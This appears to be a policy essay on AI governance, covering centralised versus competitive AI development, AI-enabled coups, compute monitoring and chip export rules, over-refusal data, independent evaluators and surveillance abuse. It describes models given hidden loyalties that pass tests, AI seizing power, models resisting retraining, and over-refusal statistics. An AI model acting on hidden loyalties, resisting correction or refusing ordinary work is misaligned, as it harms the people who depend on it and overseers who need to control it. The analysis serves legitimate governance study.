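Critics doubt that several projects could be as secure as one, because a thief needs to succeed against only the weakest. If each of five projects had an independent 5% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 23%. A single project would be safer even if its own risk were twice as high, at 10%. This comparison is too favourable to centralising if the worst-defended company also has the least capable model, since stealing that model would do less harm. A government could also forbid companies to train top models until they met a common security standard. Still, each extra project adds people who could leak information or spy, a risk that no standard removes.

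Critics also argue that an AI takeover could be a greater danger than concentrated power among people. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, below 10%. They acknowledge that many others estimate a higher risk and that they have not modelled the comparison.

People who agree about the effects of centralising AI development can still disagree about whether to do it, because they differ on how likely AI takeover is. Suppose that centralising would cut the risk of takeover by a quarter and add four percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad, which is disputed. For someone who puts the risk of takeover at 8%, centralising removes two points of that risk, less than the four it adds to the risk of dictatorship, while for someone who puts it at 40%, it removes ten points,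 more than it adds.

But a high estimate supports centralising only if centralising makes takeover less likely. If centralising instead intensified the race with China and raised the risk by a quarter, the person who started at 40% would have the most reason to oppose it. The critics' argument therefore depends heavily on how China would respond, and there is little evidence about that.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

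People who wanted to seize a country have always needed helpers, such as soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep the state running. Any of them could refuse or give the plan away. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which advanced AI could remove the need for these helpers.

A head of state or a general could replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. The automated drone army Amodei describes is one example, but the same could happen in the police or the civil service. Each replacement might be legal and even save money, so there might be no obvious moment to object.

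The leaders of an AI project could also build hidden loyalties into their models. Such a model would behave normally in tests, and an army might install it in thousands of machines before it acted on its hidden loyalty. If the model also helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons while everyone else relied on much weaker systems. An official with exclusive access might command the equivalent of thousands of expert strategists who would never leak information to journalists.

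A single project most directly makes exclusive access easier, because nobody else has a comparable model and no competitor forces the project to sell its own. It probably makes hidden loyalties easier too, because fewer outsiders have the skill to find them. If five independent teams each had a 30% chance of discovering a hidden loyalty, the chance that at least one would is 83%. But the teams would need permission to examine the model, which companies do not normally give rivals. Having more people who could leak makes a model's weights harder to protect, but it also makes it harder for leaders to plot a coup in secret. Requiring a single project to admit outside inspectors could provide some of the same protection.

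The number of projects matters less when the danger is that a president replaces soldiers and officials with obedient AI systems. The president could buy those systems from five willing companies as well as from one. Rules about what the army may buy and which orders its AI systems must refuse are more important. Having several suppliers still helps a little, since one might decline the contract or build systems that refuse such orders.

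Nobody has attempted a coup this way, so the size of the danger is a matter of judgement. But helpers are known to be important in ordinary coups, so removing the need for them would probably make a coup easier.

### Controllable AI as an instrument of power

Researchers try to make AI controllable so that it won't act against people. One argument is that better control also makes AI more useful to whoever has it, including a dictator trying to seize power, who couldn't rely on a robot army that might ignore orders.

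Others reply that uncontrolled AI leaves nobody free, including the dictator. It also protects against coups less than it seems to, because a plotter may trust an unreliable system too much. If he put AI in charge of weapons and ministries, he would remove the people who could have stopped him and who might also have stopped the AI. The AI could then take power instead of him.

The reply is right about uncontrolled AI, but it doesn't settle whose orders a controllable model should follow. A developer could train a model to obey its owner in everything, or to follow public rules that forbid helping anyone seize power. Both require good methods of control, because a developer who can't make a model behave as intended can't reliably make it refuse to help with a power grab. Forethought's proposal includes a constraint of the second kind, which would prevent the AI from being loyal to any one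 country or person.

A model that refuses to help with a coup might mistake a lawful order for part of one. The harm is limited if the model may only decline to act and may not resist being switched off or retrained. But then a plotter who can retrain the model can remove the refusal. Protection against a coup therefore depends on requiring several independent people to approve any change to the model's training.

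### Between one project and an open race

Three arrangements try to keep some of the benefits of centralising without its full concentration of power.

| Arrangement | Who trains the most capable models | What limits their power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited training project | One organisation, which may only train and test | Private companies adapt the models and sell access | Its staff have each new model before anyone else |
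| International project | Companies under contract to a group of countries | Voting rules, divided weights and shutdown switches | The largest member can dominate |
| Regulated competition | Several companies, with a central body's approval | Rival companies and duties to share | Regulators have to keep up with fast-moving companies |

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a single project could be restricted to safety testing and pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. It would share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. This would end the race in pre-training and prevent the project from monopolizing sales. The project would still have exclusive access to new models, because it has to run them to test them. If it also used each model to design the next, its staff could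 stay well ahead of everyone else.

The international version is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which countries jointly ran communications satellites. Forethought proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would ban large training runs outside the project unless the project approved them.

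Countries would vote in proportion to their shares in the project. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would not get votes. The United States could therefore decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes.

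That safeguard could fail if nobody had yet bought the 23%, or if only companies had. The United States would then hold 52 of the 77 voting points, or 67.5%, and could make even major decisions alone. The proposal's summary prevents this by also requiring the consent of two thirds of the founding members, but its draft treaty omits that requirement. Anyone who took up the treaty should restore it.

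Each founding member would also hold part of the encrypted weights. The proposal mentions Shamir's secret sharing, a method that can be illustrated with a straight line. If the encryption key is 7, three members could each receive one point on the line y = 7 + 3x, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two members can reconstruct the line and find the key where x is 0, but a single point is compatible with every possible key. More complicated curves require more points. If unlocking the weights took six of the nine founders, any four could block it, but any six of the other eight could proceed without the United States.

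Dividing the weights protects them only in storage, because a data centre has to put them back together to run the model. The proposal therefore gives the leaders of all founding members access to switches that shut down the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Its author thinks the United States might refuse. A milder alternative would let each country own a share of the chips and destroy only that share.

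The author tentatively considered an international project the best feasible option but later became more hesitant, partly because commercial incentives now seem more likely to lead companies to make AI behave as intended. The author also worries that an international project could be bureaucratic, make poor decisions and concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would.

Regulated competition would leave several companies in place but require each to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. Hadshar and Davidson also suggest making the leading company sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Rivals would be about a year behind if the leader took a year to increase it tenfold, and about a month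 behind if AI-driven research cut that time to a month. The rule would limit the leader's advantage in capability even if progress became very fast, but every sale would give thieves another place to steal powerful weights from.

Regulated competition is the best of the three to try first because it is the easiest to reverse. If regulation fails to slow the companies down, a government can still merge them. Breaking up a single project would be much harder once the president and the army depended on it. This advice would be wrong if the dangerous period were too short for a government to change course.

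### What monitoring computing power has to measure

All of these arrangements could fail if somebody trained a comparable model in secret. Computing power is a promising point of control because ideas are easy to copy, while large training runs need huge numbers of advanced chips that few companies can make. The draft treaty in Forethought's proposal would require approval to train a model using more than 10²⁷ computing operations. A chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity, performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. Reaching the threshold in 100 days would take about 290,000 such chips.

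An inspector needs to know how many chips an organisation controls, where they are, and whether large groups of them work on one job for weeks. A developer could split a training run between data centres or rent chips from several companies, so somebody also has to add up the computing power each customer uses across all data centres and companies.

The time a chip takes to respond to a signal limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip responds to a trusted server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, including the trip there and back, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It therefore can't be in China, whose southern coast is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler can delay the response to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. The chip has to sign its response with a secret key built into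 it, or another machine could respond in its place. The method can't distinguish Singapore from a Malaysian data centre just across the water.

Computing power will become a less effective chokepoint if algorithms keep improving. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell by two thirds each year, one that took 290,000 chips would take about 11,000 three years later. A regulator would then have to monitor many more cloud customers and research centres to get the same protection. Forethought's draft allows the threshold to change, so the number of people under supervision could grow without a new treaty.

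### What monitoring reveals about lawful users

Chip monitoring intrudes on far fewer people than reading conversations with AI models would, because few individuals own data centres. It can still reveal a lot about a company. A list of the company's chips and their locations shows how fast it is expanding. Records of electricity use or chip activity could show a competitor when the company is training a new model and roughly how large the model is. An inspector who examined the training data might see trade secrets or patients' records. Cloud companies would also have to identify their larger customers, which could deter a human rights group from renting computing power to analyse leaked government files.

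Careful design can limit most of this. A chip's location check could report only whether the chip is in a permitted region. Cloud companies could keep customer records themselves and report only the customers whose total use passed the threshold. A regulator could use cryptography like that in the hospital example to combine records from several companies without showing any company its rivals' customer lists.

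Inspectors can also check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a buyer has 10,000 chips and has secretly passed 1% of them to someone else, an inspector who asks to see 300 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Smaller diversions are harder to catch this way, but they matter less when a dangerous training run needs many thousands of chips.

Checking what a training run does is harder. In one design, chips record a fingerprint of the model at regular intervals. The developer later lets an inspector repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training on sealed machines at the developer's site, so the inspector doesn't have to take any data away. If the fingerprints match, the developer probably described the training honestly. This works only for chips the inspector knows about, so it depends on a reliable count. It also shows only how the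 developer trained the model, not whether the model is safe.

### American rules in late 2026

American proposals mostly concern where chips go, particularly keeping them from China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require security checks on advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and a choice of methods that includes location signals and "periodic" audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners who know when an audit is coming can move incriminating objects first. This is a serious flaw, because random sampling works only if owners can't prepare for it.

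The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the chipmaker Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

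Nvidia's later conduct is better evidence than Foster's recollection. On 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the software verifies the chips' identity and location for Commerce Department audits. It covers more than 100,000 chips and relies on signal delays and server data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Location checks therefore seem feasible when the owner cooperates. A smuggler could leave the software off, so the department would need to treat any chip that doesn't report as a reason to inspect. The software also lets customers monitor their chips' performance, which is information that auditors checking only location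 don't need.

The act had good prospects in early December. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, publicly backed the chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) explains that he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach the act and two related bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet released the final text of this one.

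Tracking exported chips doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting them remotely in another country. The Commerce Department's export control bureau announced a rule on such remote access on 15 November, and it took effect four days later (BIS, 2026). Data centres with advanced chips now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres will have to find out who owns each customer and how much computing power that customer uses.

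The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers that have their headquarters or parent company in the United States. A Brazilian cloud company may therefore have to wait for permission that an American competitor in the same city doesn't need. The rule may reduce smuggling, but it also strengthens American companies' position in other countries' AI industries.

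These measures would do little to prevent loss of control. The Chip Security Act covers chips sent abroad, and the remote-access rule depends on who the customer is. A company could train a dangerously uncontrollable model in Texas without breaking either. To prevent this, a government would have to count chips at home as well and check the largest training runs, whoever ran them.

Under Forethought's draft treaty, an international project would build the most advanced AI and also decide whether anybody else could train a large model. A separate inspectorate would be safer, because an organisation that approves its own competitors has a reason to refuse them. The inspectorate should have the same access to the project's chips as to everyone else's, since a hidden training run there could give a few people exclusive control of the most capable AI.

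## Secrecy, censorship and what the public can know

An inspector who finds a hidden training run has to decide how much to tell the public, as does a biologist who learns how a virus could become more dangerous. Both may have good reasons to keep quiet, but then people who can't see the evidence have to trust those who can, even about whether the secrecy is necessary.

### When true information is dangerous

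*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Fact-checking can't reduce this risk, because the information is true.

How to respond depends on what makes the information dangerous. *Types of information hazards* summarises Bostrom's categories. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard because the details themselves help an attacker. An idea hazard doesn't require details, because just learning that a weapon is possible can prompt someone to try making it. An attention hazard arises when someone points to dangerous material that was already available. A censor who cuts the data from a scientific paper leaves the idea in place and may draw attention to both the data and the idea.

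The case for withholding information varies by field. Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker first and publish later, and Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days for a fix. Biologists may have reason to keep some details secret for years, because defences against a virus take much longer to prepare than software repairs. In AI, a published training method could speed up rivals, including careless ones.

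A secret is worth less if other people are about to discover it. If two teams each had an independent 20% chance of finding a flaw within a year, there would be a 64% chance that neither found it. With ten teams, the chance that none found it would fall to 11%. AI agents that search for software flaws act like extra teams, so secrets about flaws probably won't last as long as they used to.

Secrecy keeps defenders uninformed as well as attackers. A hospital can't disconnect a vulnerable machine if its staff don't know about the flaw, and a vaccine researcher can't prepare for a mutation that only a few colleagues know about.

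### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely passed between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

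That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could not enforce its recommendation. The journals were willing to consider withholding the details if the government found a way to send them to scientists who needed them, but nobody found a practical way to do this.

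In January 2012 flu researchers paused such experiments for 60 days, then extended the pause to about a year. Participants at a small World Health Organization meeting, including both lead researchers, favoured full publication after a delay. In March the American board reviewed revised papers, which made clear that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board now supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June. The Dutch government had made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his final manuscript abroad.

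Supporters of publication argued that the details would help scientists recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that the agenda of the March meeting had favoured publication. The difficulty was that the people who understood the danger best were often flu researchers with an interest in publishing.

The dispute also came too late to keep the idea secret, because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011. By then the board could argue only about the data. Reviewing experiments before funding them avoids this problem, and in March 2012 the US government began requiring such reviews for some of the research it funds. No attack based on the papers is known, but that is weak evidence that publishing was wise, because such an attack was unlikely in any given year.

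### When a model declines to answer

AI companies make smaller decisions of this kind every time their models decline a question. Some refusals are mistakes. In *XSTest* (2023), Paul Röttger and colleagues gave models 250 harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of them.

Other refusals result from a deliberate choice about risk. In *FORTRESS* (2025), researchers at Scale AI paired 500 dangerous requests about national security and public safety with harmless versions. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how much dangerous help it gave, and measured how often it refused the harmless requests.

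| Model | Dangerous help (0 to 100) | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 22% |
| OpenAI o1 | 22 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66 | 1.4% |

Among these three models, those with fewer wrongful refusals are also more dangerous, but the size of the trade-off varies widely. Going from Claude to o1 would avoid 17 wrongful refusals per hundred harmless requests and raise danger by 8 points. Going from o1 to Gemini would avoid only 4 more and raise danger by another 45 points. Newer models have replaced all three, so these figures are better evidence of how refusals trade off against danger than of what users now experience.

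Better filters can improve the trade-off between preventing misuse and answering ordinary requests. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that its Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, while raising refusals in ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

A low average rate of redirected sessions can hide a large burden on one profession, as it did for biologists who used Fable 5. If 2% of sessions concerned biology and the filters redirected 80% of those, biologists would lose the best model most of the time, but this would add only 1.6 percentage points to the average. A developer that wants to show its limits are reasonable should publish separate rates for biologists and security staff. It should also tell users when it restricts an answer, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, because a scientist might otherwise plan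 an experiment around a deliberately weakened answer.

The techniques that stop chatbots from helping people make weapons can block any subject. Since 2023 Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot declines to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Publishing the list of blocked topics, but not the exact filters, would help outsiders notice if a government or company added political subjects to a list meant for weapons.

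### Training advanced AI in secret

A company can also hide the existence of a capability. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that the first company to build AGI will by default hide it for months. Only its leaders, its security staff and a few teams would know what the system could do.

Kokotajlo thinks such secrecy would make loss of control more likely. A few hurried people with a stake in the project would decide whether the system was safe, while most experts would not know it existed. Secrecy would also concentrate power, because courts, legislators and rival companies can't restrain the use of a capability they don't know about. Fewer people could check the system for hidden loyalties.

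The main objection to openness is that it makes rivals race harder. Kokotajlo used to accept this but now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out even if the American public does not. He points out that the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, even though it was kept secret from Congress.

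The comparison supports only part of his case. Soviet spies stole designs that probably saved their country time, so better protection would have been valuable. But keeping the project secret from Congress did not protect the designs. An AI company can likewise guard its weights and still tell the public what its models can do.

| What a company keeps secret | What disclosure would give rivals or attackers | What secrecy costs everyone else |
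|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model itself, with safeguards they can remove | Independent researchers can't study the model directly |
| Training methods | Faster progress, including for careless developers | Outsiders can't check whether training encourages deception |
| Capabilities | Proof that something is possible, and a reason to target the company | Nobody else can prepare or object |
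| Incidents | Clues to weaknesses that the company hasn't repaired | Victims stay unaware, and other companies may repeat the mistake |

The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights and weakest for incidents, where a short delay for repairs is usually enough. In a 2024 article in *Time*, Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that companies inform the public when they first observe a major new capability, which would not require them to release the model.

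Training methods are harder to classify, because the best evidence about a capability may also reveal how the company achieved it. In August 2026 Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible.

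The public statement may have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Disclosing the uncertainty around the estimate would have helped the public without giving a rival any training method.

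### Evaluators inside the companies

As a possible compromise, a company can show its secrets in confidence to independent experts, who publish their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't share everything publicly because some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

An earlier outside review caught an error that someone reading only Anthropic's summary would have had little chance of finding. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, partly from a staff survey, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and that the survey was weak evidence even without that mistake. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

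On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR staff had begun working inside the company. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six have Anthropic equipment and about the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. METR publishes the results and Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in predefined categories. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures as examples. Anthropic decides what belongs in each category, though METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

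OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Each assessor has its own task, and METR's is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

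| Arrangement | Who publishes | What the company may remove | What the public may not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | METR | Any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | METR | Information in the predefined categories | Whatever Anthropic places in those categories |
| Apollo's team inside OpenAI | Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | What employees told Apollo, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

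The November assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a right to redact can matter. The evaluators worked from records and interviews between August and late October and did not try the unreleased models. Most of them judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier pace. AP (2026) reported, more simply, that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

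Readers can do little to check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since faster rivals could increase the danger the assessment was about, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business. METR disclosed that the redactions mattered and described what it could, so readers at least know where they are relying on its judgement.

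Redactions had mattered much less earlier in the year. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, no company had removed anything important to the conclusions except where noted in the text. The November assessment dealt more directly with how Anthropic makes progress. If AI does more of the research behind that progress, the evidence the public most needs may also be what companies most want to keep from competitors.

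In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the companies' negotiations told Reuters that both had sought significant control over publication (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators might pass trade secrets to rivals.

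Outside access can also create new targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive but called both incidents near-misses. Keeping the evidence on the company's equipment reduces this risk and works for assessments that don't require outsiders to hold the weights.

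Independence is harder to secure. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its regulator. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority and that METR is too small for the task. METR also acknowledges some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but its work isn't worthless, since it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once.

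Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Even a fully independent evaluator would therefore have to interpret ambiguous evidence, whereas a financial auditor can apply established rules. If only six people see that evidence, other scientists can't challenge their interpretation or use the evidence to develop better standards.

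Elected representatives have had trouble seeing the evidence as well. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted November assessment. Anthropic declined on the grounds that publication could help other developers. In a letter of 4 December, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, which would meet that objection because the committee could read the document without publishing it. It could still leak, but that risk could justify supervised reading, not a complete refusal.

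### Proving that a speaker is human

Public knowledge can also suffer from too much speech of uncertain origin. One person with AI agents can post comments that seem to come from thousands of people. Websites could demand a passport from everyone, but whistleblowers and dissidents would lose their anonymity. Others might avoid sensitive subjects, as some readers did after Snowden's disclosures. Here epistemic security conflicts with privacy, though measures against attack tend to harm both.

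In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues propose a way for people to prove that they are human without revealing who they are. One version works like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person and has not already received a credential from it.
2. The applicant's phone creates a secret key. The issuer adds a matching public key to its list of valid credentials but never sees the secret.
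3. When the person joins a website, the phone proves that it holds a secret matching one of the listed keys, without showing which one. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
4. The phone combines the secret with the website's name to produce a pseudonym. The person gets the same pseudonym on every visit to that site, but an unrelated one on every other site.

The website can therefore stop someone from opening a thousand accounts or returning after a ban. Even if the website and the issuer compared their records, they could not identify a commenter from the credential, though they still might from an internet address or writing style.

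A credential also can't show that a person wrote the words, since people can paste in AI-written text or rent out their credentials. A single issuer of credentials could limit everyone to one account, but it could also exclude a critic from public discussion by refusing to issue one. If a website accepted five issuers, each person could have up to five accounts, and a campaign with 100,000 fake accounts would need at least 20,000 people to rent out all of theirs. At $20 per account, that would cost $2 million, which would stop most pranksters but not a government.

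The best-known attempt is World, a project that Altman co-founded before the proposal appeared. It scans people's irises to check that nobody registers twice. World says it deletes the images and divides the remaining data among several parties, much as the hospitals divided their counts. Regulators have still objected, because people can't change their irises if the data is stolen. Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting data in March 2024, and in May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the data it had collected there.

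Governments are also building systems that could support such credentials. European Union law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. In 2024 a group of cryptographers warned that the planned design would let organisations link a person's separate uses of the wallet, and recommended anonymous credentials instead. Google added zero-knowledge proofs of age to its wallet in 2025, which shows that the cryptography can work on ordinary phones.

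Many websites still ask for identity documents. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers who breached a contractor might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' IDs, some of them submitted to prove age. A law that requires proof of age or of being human could prevent such leaks by making websites accept an anonymous credential and forbidding them to keep copies of documents.

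## Keeping protective powers from being abused

A law that bans websites from keeping copies of identity documents protects people only until a later parliament repeals it or officials stop enforcing it. Other limits on protective measures are just as fragile, so anyone adopting a measure has to consider what people with different aims could later do with it.

### How a safety measure becomes an instrument of power

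Function creep usually starts with data that officials already hold. Singapore's use of contact-tracing records in a murder case was a mild example. Moscow's authorities went much further with Sfera, a facial recognition system introduced to speed up metro payments. Sania, Ziosi and Barez report in *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) that by 2022 police had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Some past protesters said that police arrested them pre-emptively before major holidays.

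Emergency powers can outlast the emergency even when the law sets an end date. After bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people in November 1974, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within about a week. The act let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge, and it would lapse after six months unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it for 26 years, then made many of the powers permanent in the Terrorism Act 2000. Terrorist attacks continued for much of that time, so renewing the act was not necessarily an abuse, but the end date did little to limit how long the powers lasted.

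A government can capture an oversight body by appointing allies to it, or weaken it by leaving seats empty. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The board therefore had no quorum in 2026, when its staff wrote the favourable report on Section 702. Nobody has shown that the removals changed the report's conclusions, but readers can no longer rule it out.

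A later government can also abuse a system that its founders ran honestly. Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities recorded residents' religion in their population registers for ordinary administrative purposes. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used the registers, together with a compulsory registration of Jews, to find people to deport. About three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands were murdered, a much higher share than in Belgium or France. Historians give several reasons for the difference, including the quality of Dutch records. In March 1943 members of the resistance set fire to Amsterdam's registry but destroyed only about 15% of the files.

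### How a small yearly risk adds up

Suppose that a surveillance system has a 0.5% chance of serious abuse each year. The chance of at least one serious abuse is then about 2.5% over five years, 22% over 50 years (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) and 39% over a century. The risk also accumulates if a government builds the system in advance and leaves it switched off, as Bostrom suggests for his High-tech Panopticon, because a later government can switch it on.

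The 0.5% is only an illustration, and the real risk would vary between governments. If one government in ten had a 5% yearly chance of abusing the system and the others never would, the average would still be 0.5%. Officials could therefore truthfully say that they would never misuse the system and still be wrong to build it.

The harm also depends on whether people can end the abuse. If they can, and it takes them four years on average, a 50-year period would contain about one year of abuse on average, compared with about six if they can't. The gap widens over longer periods because abuse that can't be ended continues for the rest of the period. Over 500 years, the average would be about 10 years if people can end the abuse and nearly 320 if they can't.

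If abuse is reversible, a government can try a measure and correct it. Safeguards that expose abuse quickly are then very valuable, since halving how long abuse lasts does about as much good as halving how often it starts. Exposure comes too late when abuse is permanent, so the government can only make such abuse less likely or run the system for fewer years. Abuse is most likely to become permanent when the system helps its controllers defeat the courts, voters and journalists who might otherwise stop them, with an AI-enabled coup as the extreme case. Even reversible abuse can do permanent harm to individuals, for example if the state kills them.

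### Surveillance systems in democracies and autocracies

Sania and colleagues published a comparison of six AI systems in June 2026. They traced each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current use, and then looked for features that support six authoritarian practices, such as weakening accountability and punishing people before they have done anything. They relied mostly on public sources, including procurement notices, audits, journalism and leaked screenshots, which they examined in July and August 2025.

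| System | Official purpose | What Sania and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras, United States | Reading number plates for policing | Users must give a reason for each search but often write something vague |
| Facial recognition vans, Britain | Finding suspects | Police operators have wide discretion over what counts as proportionate use |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and the city closed it after audits |
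| Lavender, Gaza | Identifying militants for the Israeli military | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each target, though the military says they verify targets properly |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang | Identifying security threats | It combines medical, location and household data on Uyghurs, and simple rules determine whom police detain |
| Sfera, Moscow | Metro payments | Police used it against protesters |

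Sania and colleagues found that many of the same features enable abuse in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected the features to differ greatly. The Xinjiang system shows that repression doesn't require advanced AI, because its rules for detaining people are crude even though its cameras are sophisticated.

The Xinjiang and Moscow systems are the most centralised of the six. Few institutions can veto what their operators do, and a 2022 Russian law on biometric data exempts law enforcement and security agencies from its restrictions. Flock's network is the most fragmented, with cameras in more than 6,000 cities. Its local customers, including businesses and homeowners' associations, own the data. These customers and the police share data informally, which has let federal agencies get around state restrictions. Flock can't detect abuse by its users,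 and no single authority can dismantle the network.

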